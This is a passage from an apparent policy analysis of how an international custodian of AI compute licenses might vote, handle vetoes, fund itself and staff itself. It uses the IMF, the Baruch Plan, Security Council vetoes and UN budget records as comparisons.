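Whether an outvoted power stays or leaves seems to depend on what it would lose by leaving. The Christian Science Monitor reported that during the 1982 boycott, the State Department reviewed American membership of the IAEA and concluded that the agency was valuable to the United States. UNESCO offered the United States much less. A handful of cases cannot prove the pattern, especially since great powers usually try to avoid votes they expect to lose, and avoided votes leave no voting record.

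For a country with most of the world's AI chips, complying with a lost vote could mean leaving data centers idle. It could instead refuse entry to the custodian's staff or withdraw the engineers who maintain the locks. Its locked chips would make leaving expensive at first, but a country that could design and obtain new ones might build them without locks, and the custodian would then be unable to monitor most of the world's frontier computing. A majority that understood this would hesitate to outvote that country.

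The majorities also included powerful states. The Soviet Union voted against Israel's credentials in 1982, Russia and China supported the Dubai treaty, and the United States and Britain backed the OPCW decision. The same would probably happen on a compute panel with equal votes, where chip-rich members would have more to fear from a rival that was better at winning small countries' votes than from those countries acting alone.

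### Weighting votes by economic size or by chips

Weighted voting gives a state more votes if it has more at stake. The best-known example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Each member has the same small number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its quota, which is the money it commits to the fund. Quotas roughly follow the size of members' economies. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but the most important ones, such as changing the quotas, need 85% of all votes.

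Some IMF decisions require 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block these decisions alone, although no rule gives it a veto by name. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that moved votes toward emerging economies, but it took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress agreed to it.

The United States has never been outvoted at the IMF the way it was at the IAEA in 1982, and it has never left the IMF. The disadvantage of the IMF's weighted voting is that the states favored by the old weights can block new ones. China has about 6% of the votes, far below its share of the world economy.

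To see how such rules would work for compute, suppose a panel has ten members and 100 votes, divided according to chips. In this invented example, State A has 60 votes, State B has 24, and eight smaller states have 2 each.

| Rule for approving a license | Smallest group that can approve | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote; 6 of 10 states | Any six states | Nobody |
| Weighted; more than 50 votes | A | A |
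| Weighted; at least 85 votes | A, B and one smaller state | A or B |
| Double majority; 6 states with more than 50 votes | A and any five others | A |
| Double majority; 6 states with at least 85 votes | A, B and four smaller states | A or B |

With equal votes, six small states holding 12% of the chips could overrule both large ones. A weighted simple majority would let State A decide every authorization alone. Under the 85% rule, no one could overrule A or B, but the smaller states would be almost powerless, since all eight would have to refuse together to block anything.

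Small changes in the weights can decide who has a veto. If votes followed the real shares of the largest known AI clusters in 2025, the United States would have 75, China 15 and all other countries 10. Under the 85% rule, China would just miss a veto, because the remaining votes would total exactly 85. China would presumably demand another vote or a higher threshold before joining.

The number of chips a country has is also a worse basis for voting weights than the size of its economy. A state could gain votes by building more data centers, so a treaty meant to slow an AI race might reward states for racing. Fixing the voting weights on the day of signature would remove that incentive, but they would soon be out of date. Governments would also have to agree on how many chips each country had.

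### Requiring two majorities at once

A double majority requires both enough states and enough weighted votes. Changes to the IMF's founding treaty need the approval of three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. The Council of the European Union approves many laws if 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, agree.

On the ten-member panel, the stricter double majority would keep the vetoes of A and B and give the smaller states some influence, because any five of them could block an approval. The looser version would protect only A. State B could refuse and still have to accept whatever A and five small states decided, which is roughly the position Russia says it is in at the OPCW. The European rule also requires at least four states to block a law, so that a few large countries cannot do it alone. On this panel, that requirement would remove both vetoes and bring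 back the problem of equal votes.

The chips could enforce a simple version. Aarne and Petrie describe devices with two security processors, each made by one of two rival blocs. A device would lock down if its processors' outputs did not match. Countries outside the blocs would have no vote, but they could trust such a device as long as they did not expect the two blocs to collude.

Whichever formula gave a state a veto, the state could use it to shut down a rival's data centers if the panel had to approve licenses, or to protect its own if the panel had to vote to withhold them.

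## The Security Council veto record as a guide to keys held by states

Great powers have considered a custodian that none of them could block once before, in 1946, when the United States proposed an international atomic energy authority whose punishments no state could veto. The Soviet Union refused. Both countries had insisted on vetoes in the UN Security Council a year earlier. The Council's record since then is the best available guide to what governments might do with keys that each could withhold.

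### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic work dangerous to world security and license the rest. States would face penalties for running a dangerous project without a license. Once adequate controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

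Under the UN Charter, a permanent member that broke these rules could veto its own punishment. Baruch therefore wanted no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic weapons. He also argued there would be no time for long debates. A state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first. In the *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he calls the American proposals one-sided and an attempt to secure a monopoly, since they postponed the ban until a full system of controls existed. He also said that losing the veto would violate the Charter, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Commission adopted the American plan on 30 December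 by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Moscow might have rejected any plan that left it without a bomb, so the Soviet refusal does not prove that the veto was the decisive issue. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

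The same papers show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Molotov said the following month that no government could use its veto to obstruct the inspectors' daily work, but the Soviet Union would have kept its veto over punishment. The offer may have been a tactic, because a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the country appeared to oppose all verification. The American offer also gave up less than it seemed to, because the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN in 1946 and so had little need of a veto.

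Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) drew lessons for AI from this period in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but the support may be tenuous and cynical.

Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared an earlier version of the plan, thought the fight over the veto was pointless because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule. Chips that stop without a license would weaken that argument, because a custodian could punish a great power just by not signing its licenses. A great power would therefore have more reason to demand a veto over a compute custodian than Stalin had in 1946.

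### Article 27(3) and the price of membership

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorize the use of force. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, non-procedural decisions need nine votes from the Council's 15 members, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any of the five permanent members can therefore block such a decision by voting against it. By long practice, abstaining or being absent does not count as a veto.

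The UN's founders were trying to avoid the failures of the League of Nations. Any member of the League's council could block action, and the United States never joined. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work, explains that the founders restricted the veto to the major powers to reduce deadlock and give those powers a stake in the UN's success. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on this arrangement at Yalta in February 1945.

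At the San Francisco conference that spring, smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of states and that naming permanent members in the Charter would make it hard for the UN to adapt when power shifted. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto but had also torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy of the draft.

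The sponsoring governments made a better argument in a joint statement, which said the permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act, on a matter as serious as peace and security, because of a decision they had not agreed to. They were thinking mainly of being ordered to send troops. A compute treaty would not require troops, but it could stop a country from using its own data centers, and a major power would probably insist on consenting to that too.

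Article 27(3) of the UN Charter limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Members have largely ignored this rule for decades, and it does not cover votes on sanctions or force. A compute treaty could similarly bar a keyholder from ruling on its own companies. Under such a rule, if every keyholder normally had to sign, engineers would have to give each country's chips a different list of required keys.

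### Who has used the veto, and for what

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes cast against 265 proposals up to 7 April 2026. It leaves out two from private votes on the choice of Secretary-General.

| Permanent member | Before 1990 | 1990 to April 2026 | Total | On admitting new UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 | 51 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
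| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| All five | 232 | 88 | 320 | 60 |

Russia and China each cast another veto in September 2026, so the total is now at least 322.

The state that uses the veto most has changed as the majority at the UN has shifted. Until the mid-1960s most members leaned toward the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed often while the United States never did. Then decolonization brought in dozens of new states. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has cast more than any other permanent member since. A government that is sure of a majority on a compute panel today might therefore still want a veto in case it later loses that majority.

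Permanent members have often used the veto to protect friendly states. Security Council Report finds that the United States has most often used it to block decisions it considered harmful to Israel. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them together with China. The United States, Britain and France jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, when all three had strong economic ties with the apartheid government. The last British and French vetoes, in December 1989, helped the United States avoid condemnation for invading Panama.

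Deadlock has become more common. Permanent members vetoed 37 drafts from 2015 to 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years. The seven drafts they vetoed in 2024 were the most since 1986.

These totals include repeated Soviet vetoes of the same countries' applications to join the UN, and they count a draft blocked by three members three times. They also leave out every draft that governments dropped because they expected a veto. Diplomats call this a pocket veto, and Security Council Report includes documenting such cases in its list of possible reforms. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Council for authorization, because its members expected Russia, and possibly China, to refuse. Such decisions, along with better relations between the powers, may help explain why only ten drafts were vetoed in the 1990s.

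A compute panel's records would have the same gap. A company that expected China to refuse a training run might shrink the run or never apply, and the log would contain no refusal. The panel could publish withdrawn applications, but companies would object to revealing their plans.

### Attempts to work around deadlock

The General Assembly tried to get around the veto in 1950. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council that June, which allowed the other members to authorize the defense of South Korea. After it returned and began blocking further action, the Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution. The resolution lets the Assembly meet in an emergency session and recommend action, including the use of force, if a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace. Any nine Council members can call the session, and the permanent members cannot veto the call because it is procedural.

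The procedure worked best during the Suez crisis of 1956. In November, after Britain and France had vetoed calls for a ceasefire, the Assembly created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, which gave the two countries a dignified way to leave Egypt. American financial pressure also had much to do with their withdrawal. That same month the Assembly called on the Soviet Union to leave Hungary, but Soviet troops stayed. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and Russia did not comply. Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so a great power can ignore them unless another great power adds pressure.

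In April 2022 the Assembly adopted a milder rule, proposed by Liechtenstein, that requires it to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the matter, unless an emergency session is already dealing with it. France, Britain and the United States were among the 83 sponsors. The rule does not require the vetoing state to explain itself, but Security Council Report says every vetoing state has chosen to speak. It lists 13 such debates up to the end of 2025.

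The rule has made vetoes more public, but there is little sign that it has made them rarer. Vetoes peaked in 2024, two years after the rule was adopted, though there might have been even more without it. The heaviest users of the veto have also not joined voluntary pledges to limit it. By early 2026, 130 states had promised not to vote against credible draft resolutions to stop mass atrocities, but France and Britain were the only permanent members among them.

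Neither remedy would help much with a missing signature. An assembly could condemn a keyholder by 141 votes to 5, but the chips still would not run. Designers would have to build the workaround into the chips beforehand, as Aarne and Petrie do by letting a majority of approvers extend the current rules.

### One refusal under each default

A Council veto normally stops states from acting together but leaves each free to carry on as before, whereas a keyholder's refusal could stop the computing itself. For example, if the five permanent members each held a key and every data center's license needed all five signatures, Russia could refuse to license American data centers until Western sanctions ended. What happens when a license expires without renewal would determine how much that refusal mattered and whether Russia could protect a training run of its own.

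| Default on expiry | Russia refuses to license American data centers | The other four want to stop a Russian training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stop | They shut down when their licenses run out | Any one of the four can stop it by not signing |
| Chips keep running | They continue on the old terms | Russia can block the order to stop |
| Chips fall back to limited use | They run approved models but cannot train large new ones | Any one of the four can reduce it to limited use |

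The Security Council usually resembles the second row, where each power can protect itself and Russia's refusal does not harm the United States. In the first row, any one of the five powers can harm the others by refusing. The United States could retaliate by refusing to license Russian data centers, but Russia would lose less because, like Britain and France, it has little frontier computing.

Limited use would reduce the damage, but the frontier laboratories would still lose their most valuable work, and Russia would still have something to bargain with.

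Requiring every keyholder to sign would also be stricter than the Council's own rule, because it leaves no room for abstention. China often abstains when Russia casts a lone veto, which lets it avoid offending either side. A Chinese keyholder would have to either sign or block the license, because a chip that needs five signatures would reject a license with only four, whatever the reason. To allow abstention, a treaty could let a state sign a statement that it neither supports nor opposes a request, and have the chips accept that in place of approval.

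### When the Council's own mandates expire

The best evidence about refused renewals comes from the Council's temporary mandates, which end unless it votes to continue them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel of experts monitoring the restored sanctions on Iran. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that 11 members voted for it and two abstained. The panel's mandate was due to expire nine days later. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the General Assembly held its required debate on 1 October, after the expiry date. In 2024, Russia ended the work of a similar panel on North Korea by vetoing its renewal.

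The Council's arrangement for aid to Syria shows how a state can use an expiry date to bargain. UN convoys carried food and medicine from Turkey into rebel-held areas without the consent of the Syrian government, Russia's ally, under an authorization that the Council had to keep renewing. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a one-year renewal, and four days later the Council settled for the six months Russia wanted. A year later Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal, and the authorization lapsed. The main crossing reopened to UN convoys that September, with the Syrian government's permission.

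A keyholder could do the same with compute licenses by demanding shorter terms, which would give it more frequent chances to refuse. It could eventually let the system lapse in favor of an arrangement that suited an ally. The other members had good reason to compromise over Syria because several million people depended on the aid. With compute licenses, the owners of idle data centers would press their governments to compromise.

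### Whether the veto is worth its price

The strongest argument for the veto is that it has helped keep rivals in one organization. Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League, while no permanent member has left the UN. The veto is unlikely to be the only reason, since nuclear weapons also made these states more careful with one another. But a state that can block hostile decisions has less reason to leave, and leaving would mean giving up its veto. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council and so could not veto the resolutions supporting South Korea.

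A veto also stops a majority from using an organization against one of the great powers. For compute, that protection depends on what happens when no license is signed. If chips stop without a signature, a major power needs the right to keep its own data centers running, and a veto over everyone's licenses does not provide that right. Letting each keyholder license its own chips would provide it, but the custodian could then not restrain any keyholder.

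The record of vetoes that shielded allies suggests that the exemption would spread to keyholders' allies. A company in a friendly country might rely on a keyholder to block an order against it, much as Syria relied on Russia. A stop default would prevent this, because the other keyholders could let the company's license expire. That default therefore best restrains a keyholder's allies, but it also leaves rivals most exposed to each other.

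Vetoes also invite bargaining over unrelated matters. Security Council Report's *The Veto* notes that permanent members sometimes use the veto to promote a single issue that is particularly important to them. For China, that issue has been Taiwan. In January 1997 China vetoed sending observers to monitor a ceasefire in Guatemala, which recognized Taiwan, and relented ten days later after talks with the Guatemalan government. In February 1999 it vetoed the renewal of a peacekeeping force in Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia had recognized Taiwan, and the force had to close. China said the mission had done its job, but few other governments believed that was why it cast the veto.

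China lost almost nothing by refusing in either case, and the peacekeepers had no way to replace its vote. A keyholder with few chips of its own would be in a similar position and could ask for far more valuable concessions. A 4-of-5 rule would prevent this only if the United States and China each gave up their veto.

### A panel that nobody can change

The five states that received permanent seats in 1945 still have them. The People's Republic of China took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan in 1971, and Russia inherited the Soviet seat in 1991. The UN added four elected members in 1965, but no state has gained or lost a veto. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* reports that critics consider the membership outdated and think this undermines the Council's legitimacy. India, now the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat.

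Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the support of two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can veto the loss of its own veto. A rule that every keyholder must sign would likewise let each one block its own removal if the rule also covered changes to the list of keyholders. Power over computing could shift much faster than military power did after 1945, since a country with enough electricity and money can build a large cluster within a few years. If the treaty gave keys only to today's leading countries in computing, a country that later built many data centers might refuse to install chips that required their authorization.

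Hardware turnover offers a way to replace keyholders that has no equivalent in the Charter. AI chips become outdated within several years, and factories could load each new generation with the public keys of a revised panel. The old keyholders would lose their power gradually, as owners replaced their machines. But the body supervising the factories would have to agree to the new list, and if the existing keyholders ran that body by consensus, any one of them could block its own removal. The treaty could instead make the list expire after, say, ten years. Governments would then have to decide in advance what the factories should do if there was no agreement on a new list.

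## Budget records and the influence of those who pay

A state that has no veto, or would rather not be seen using one, can withhold its contributions instead. If governments held the keys themselves, they could keep signing at their own expense, but a secretariat must pay its engineers every month and usually has little income beyond its members' contributions. The UN's largest contributor paid it almost nothing between January 2025 and September 2026. The UN's accounts for that period show how an organization copes with such a loss and give some idea of what the contributor gained by withholding payment.

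### Assessed shares and the two-year rule

UN members decide every three years how to divide the regular budget, using a formula based mainly on national income. Poor and heavily indebted countries get a discount, and no state pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%. The 2026 budget was $3.45 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). The United States owed 22% of it, China 20% and Japan 6.9%. Peacekeeping has a separate budget, and the permanent members of the Security Council pay a larger share of it than they do of the regular budget.

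Schaefer (2026) complained to a US House committee that the states with the smallest assessments owe less than $40,000 a year but have the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. American governments have sometimes left organizations where they kept losing arguments. A state gives up less by withholding money in protest, because it remains a member.

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its General Assembly vote when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception if conditions beyond the member's control prevented it from paying. The IAEA Statute has almost the same rule. 1News' *UN faces imminent financial collapse without urgent action, chief says* (2026) reports that Venezuela had lost its Assembly vote by January 2026.

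Great powers have found it easier to avoid losing their General Assembly vote over unpaid dues. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to pay for UN peacekeeping, including the Congo operation, which Khrushchev had denounced. By late 1964 it was more than two years behind. The Assembly then avoided formal votes for almost a whole session so that it would not have to decide whether Moscow could vote. In 1965 the United States gave up trying to enforce the rule.

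In 2026 the United States avoided losing its UN vote by paying a small part of its debt. Schaefer puts its regular and peacekeeping assessments at about $2.2 billion for the year, so two years' dues would be roughly $4.4 billion. It owed about $5 billion in August and paid $827 million in September, which left $4.26 billion at the end of the month. A UN spokesman said the payments had removed the risk of losing the vote in 2027, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

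Article 19 does not affect a state's vote in the Security Council. If a compute treaty had the same rule, a government could withhold its dues indefinitely and still keep its seat on the panel and any key it held.

### Voluntary money at the IAEA and the World Health Organization

| Body | Budget | Largest payers of assessed dues | Voluntary money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | $3.45 billion for 2026 | United States 22%, China 20%, Japan 6.9% | Little in the regular budget; across all UN agencies, roughly three fifths of income is earmarked |
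| IAEA | A little over €400 million a year | United States, about a quarter | Pays for most technical aid and part of safeguards |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | $4.2 billion for 2026–27, not counting emergency appeals and polio | China, since the United States left | About two thirds, mostly earmarked |

Member states' assessed contributions pay for most of the IAEA's inspections. In the early 2020s the agency spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, and voluntary contributions added about €20 to 25 million. The voluntary figure understates how much the inspectors rely on donors, because about twenty governments also lend them experts, test their equipment or analyze their samples.

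The IAEA has depended most on donors when its work suddenly grew. Monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran cost it €9.2 million a year. In 2020, four years after the work began, it still needed €4.4 million of that from voluntary contributions. The governments that most wanted Iran closely monitored were therefore paying for much of the monitoring. Nobody has shown that this funding changed what inspectors reported, but it makes it easier for Iran to claim that the agency serves its enemies.

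Governments kept the WHO's dues so low for decades that by the 2010s the dues covered less than a fifth of its spending. In 2022 members agreed to raise them in steps to half of the basic budget. The United States had given about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, mostly as voluntary contributions, so the WHO lost far more than the US dues when the country left.

### The UN runs out of cash

By December 2025, 145 of the UN's 193 members had paid that year's dues in full, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). But at the end of September, the United States alone owed $1,495 million of the $1,870 million then outstanding, according to a United Nations chart (2025). China did not pay in full until 29 October.

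By October 2025, the secretariat had borrowed everything in its Working Capital Fund, the main reserve for late payments, and expected to turn next to a second reserve, the Special Account. After that, only surplus cash from closed war crimes tribunals would remain (United Nations, 2025). Arrears reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of the year. *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* (Massoud, 2026) describes a letter in which Secretary-General António Guterres gave this warning and distinguished late payments, which the UN had survived before, from decisions not to pay at all.

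By the end of April 2026, members owed the UN $2.8 billion, and the United States accounted for 73% of it. The UN's management chief, Catherine Pollard, said there was enough cash to last until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026).

One of the UN's own rules was making the shortage worse. The secretariat had to credit unspent money against members' future dues, even money it had never received. Members who had paid then owed less the following year, so the next shortage was larger. In June 2026, members agreed to a four-year trial under which the UN returns only money it has. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026) reports that the controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected this to save more than $1.2 billion over twelve months. He still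 warned on 1 July that a late payment by either the United States or China could mean collapse in September, according to the Russian news agency RIA.

The United States paid $725 million toward the UN's regular budget on 15 September. *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in October an Indian diplomat put the remaining arrears at $1.46 billion for the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping. The United States owed about nine tenths of the regular budget arrears.

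IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the UN's 2026 budget was $270 million, or about 7%, lower than its 2025 budget. The UN is abolishing about 2,900 posts, 19% of those in its regular budget, and by September 2026 it was completing the departure of more than 1,000 employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). Peacekeeping missions cut their spending by 15% because governments had said they would pay less. Guterres has proposed cutting another $40.8 million and more posts in 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

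### What the United States gained by withholding

The Trump administration told other UN members in April 2026 that it would pay a "significant" part of its debt if the Secretary-General changed the pension system and removed more senior posts, among other things. An American official said in August that any payment would depend on further reform, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). The UN cut staff, as Washington wanted, but this does not show that it accepted American priorities, because an organization without cash has to shrink whatever its members think.

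An older case is better evidence that withholding works. In the late 1990s, when the United States was close to losing its Assembly vote, Congress passed the Helms-Biden agreement, a law that released the overdue money in stages as the UN met American conditions. One condition was a smaller American share of the budget. In December 2000 the other members lowered the maximum share for any member from 25% to 22%, and they have paid the difference since then.

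Congress has had less success with a newer requirement that the State Department sign agreements giving American auditors access to the financial records of each organization that receives American money. In June 2026 the department reported that it had not concluded any such agreements with UN bodies. A government might make a similar demand of a compute custodian, whose files would include rivals' training plans.

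### Leaving altogether

The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. Also in January 2026, he told American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organizations, 31 of them in the UN system, including UN Women and the UN's climate convention.

The WHO cut its planned 2026–27 spending on basic programs by a fifth, from $5.3 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. Wiredesk's *US begins process to pay $725m to UN* (2026) says the American exit forced the WHO to cut a quarter of its staff. European governments were also cutting health aid at the time, so the exit was probably the largest cause but not the only one.

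UNESCO was better prepared to lose American funding in 2025 because it had already lost it in 2011. An American law bars funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine as a full member, and when UNESCO did so that year, it immediately lost 22% of its regular budget. It froze hiring, cut programs and found other donors. When Washington announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026, American money made up about 8% of UNESCO's total income, and UNESCO said it was not planning layoffs. The 2011 cutoff was automatic, and although the administration at the time opposed it, it could not pay without a change in the law. A custodian of AI compute authorization could also lose its funding because of an old law, even if the government in office supported it.

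The United States did not leave the IAEA, which serves its permanent interest in knowing what other countries do with their uranium. A compute custodian might benefit from the same kind of interest as long as its largest funder worried more about its rivals' data centers than about restrictions on its own.

### Donors who choose what their money does

Earmarking is a less visible form of influence than withholding, because the donor still pays. In *Trojan Multilateralism* (2013), Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods argued that donors were using multilateral health bodies to pursue national goals. Erin Graham argues more broadly in *Transforming International Institutions* (2023) that as voluntary contributions replaced dues at the UN, individual donors took over decisions that the members had once made together. If donors have already assigned 80% of an agency's money, its governing board can vote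 only on the rest, and the agency acts as a contractor for each donor separately.

Funders could influence reviews of training runs in the same way. Suppose State A offered to pay for 20 extra inspectors, provided that they worked only on State B's data centers. Their reports might all be accurate, but the custodian would find more violations in B simply because it looked harder there.

The World Bank's trust funds hold money that donors have earmarked. In *Which Donors, Which Funds?* (2017), Bernhard Reinsberg, Katharina Michaelowa and Stephen Knack found that governments giving to these funds pooled their money for global problems and fragile states but preferred to give alone where they had strong national interests. Erin Graham and Alexandria Serdaru (2020) argued from the history of climate funds that when rich states fail to get more votes than others, they seek rules that let them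 earmark their contributions. If both findings apply to AI compute authorization, a custodian whose members have equal votes and large national interests at stake would attract a lot of earmarked money.

*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, by Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg (2023), provides the best quantitative evidence on performance. They compared 7,571 projects at the World Bank and five other organizations and found that earmarked funding was associated with higher costs and worse results. They attribute this to each donor wanting its own reports, which take staff away from the project. Donors may also earmark money for projects that would have been difficult anyway, a possibility the researchers tried to control for statistically but could not entirely rule out. The projects involved roads, farms and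 schools rather than inspections, but an inspector who had to account separately to several governments would lose time in the same way.

Defenders of earmarking reply that the choice is often between earmarked money and none. Governments have held many regular budgets close to flat for years while giving the same organizations more and more work. Without voluntary money, the IAEA would have had to move inspectors from work in other countries to monitor the Iran deal, or do less in Iran. The WHO's polio campaign has also relied mainly on earmarked gifts. This argument is persuasive for work that the members have jointly approved but failed to fund, but much weaker for work that only the donor wants. A compute treaty could accept earmarked gifts for laboratories, training and equipment but require assessed money for anyone who reviews or signs requests.

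### Two payers, one of which stops

Suppose a compute custodian spends $200 million a year, and States A and B each pay half. If B stops paying, the custodian has a shortfall of $100 million a year. A $100 million reserve, equal to six months of spending, would cover that shortfall for a year.

| Reserve | Lasts, with no cuts | Lasts, with spending cut by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 6 months | 10 months |
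| $100 million | 12 months | 20 months |
| $200 million | 24 months | 40 months |

If members who cover a share *s* of the budget stop paying, a reserve worth *r* months of spending lasts *r*/*s* months. The UN's Working Capital Fund, which members raised to $250 million in 2023, covers less than a month of the regular budget. If only the United States' 22% share were missing, the fund would last about four months.

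These figures assume that A pays a little each month. If A paid its whole share on 29 October, as China did at the UN in 2025, the custodian would need about $165 million to operate for almost ten months with no income. With a reserve of $100 million, it would run out of money at the end of June, and three-month licenses signed that month would expire by the end of September, weeks before A's money arrived.

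The UN's old rule on unspent money would be disastrous here. With no reserve, the custodian would receive $100 million in the first year, leave the other $100 million of its budget unspent, and have to credit that sum to its members, $50 million each. If the credit applied the next year, A, which had never missed a payment, would owe only $50 million, then $25 million, then $12.5 million.

If chips kept running without new licenses, B could escape control just by waiting for the money to run out. If they stopped, A would have a strong reason to cover the missing $100 million, which is small compared with the value of a country's frontier computing. A would then be the custodian's only funder, and B could claim with some justification that A had bought it. Either government could apparently also block the money without falling into arrears, because the draft US-China agreement lets its two-member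 council adopt the budget.

### An endowment, fees or a cap

With an endowment, the states would no longer decide each year whether to pay. If the custodian could safely spend 4% of its capital a year, it would need $5 billion, or $2.5 billion from each state at the start. Few international bodies have anything like this, though the UN University in Tokyo is partly funded by an endowment that Japan began in the 1970s. The government of the country holding the money could freeze it, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Splitting the money between several countries and currencies would reduce that risk. A large endowment would also protect a lazy or incompetent secretariat from members with good reason to cut its budget.

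Fees could raise the same money with very little burden on the industry. A yearly fee of about $10 on each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimated would raise $200 million, and such chips can cost $30,000 each. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles international patent applications, already gets more than 90% of its income from fees and has largely avoided the UN's cash crisis.

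However, a patent office's fees come from applicants in many countries, while AI computing is concentrated in a few. If data centers paid in proportion to their computing power, about 75% of the money would come from the United States, more than three times its share of the UN budget. The US government could forbid data center companies to pay by imposing sanctions on the custodian. A fee on chip manufacturers would be simpler to collect but would depend on even fewer governments. A charge for each approval would reward the custodian for approving requests, and a charge on sales would cut its income if it ever had to halt the industry's growth. A flat annual charge on every installed chip would avoid both problems.

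A cap on any one state's share would spread the risk. Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, proposed lowering the UN's cap to about 10% in 1985 for this reason. If a state paying 10% of the budget stopped, a six-month reserve could cover the gap for five years, compared with 27 months for a state paying 22% and 12 months for one paying 50%. But a 10% cap needs at least ten payers, so it wouldn't work for a treaty between two countries. It would also shift more of the bill to states with hardly any AI chips, which would expect votes in return. Close allies could still stop paying together.

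If a custodian starts with only two members, having them pay several years' dues in advance looks more practical than a full endowment. Three years' dues would come to $300 million from each state. This would prevent either state from quickly causing a crisis by withholding dues, while still letting it refuse to refill the fund if the secretariat performed badly.

The custodian could also enforce payment in a way the UN cannot, by refusing to license a state's chips until the state had paid. That would make default rare, but a rival could exploit the rule. Russia reminded the UN's budget committee in June 2026 that sanctions can obstruct the bank transfers states use to pay their dues. A country able to block B's payments could put B in arrears so that the custodian would shut down B's data centers. To prevent this, the treaty would need to count money placed in a neutral account as paid,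 even if the custodian could not yet collect it.

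## Staffing records on fixed terms and the recruitment of technical experts

A custodian could run short of experts even if it held several years' dues in reserve. The IAEA and the OPCW, the agencies it would most resemble, require most professional staff to leave after about seven years and have to replace them from a small pool of specialists.

### Why the agencies limit careers

The IAEA's *Professional staff* page gives two main reasons for rotating staff. Member states get their nationals back with new expertise, and the agency regularly gains fresh knowledge. A first contract usually lasts three years, and total service is normally limited to seven. Rotation also opens posts regularly, so countries with few nationals on the staff have more chances to compete for them.

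According to CBW Events, which follows the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW's limit was meant to stop it from becoming a career organization. The limit prevents any group of officials from staying long enough to run the agency as its own. FICSA's *ICSC Appointment Types and Staff Categories* explains that the UN system's standard contracts include open-ended ones, so the members chose this arrangement freely. Staff have challenged the limits without success. The ILO tribunal that ruled for Bustani dismissed a complaint about the OPCW's policy, listed in FICSA's *ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review*, and later dismissed one about the IAEA's policy.

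### Exceptions at the OPCW

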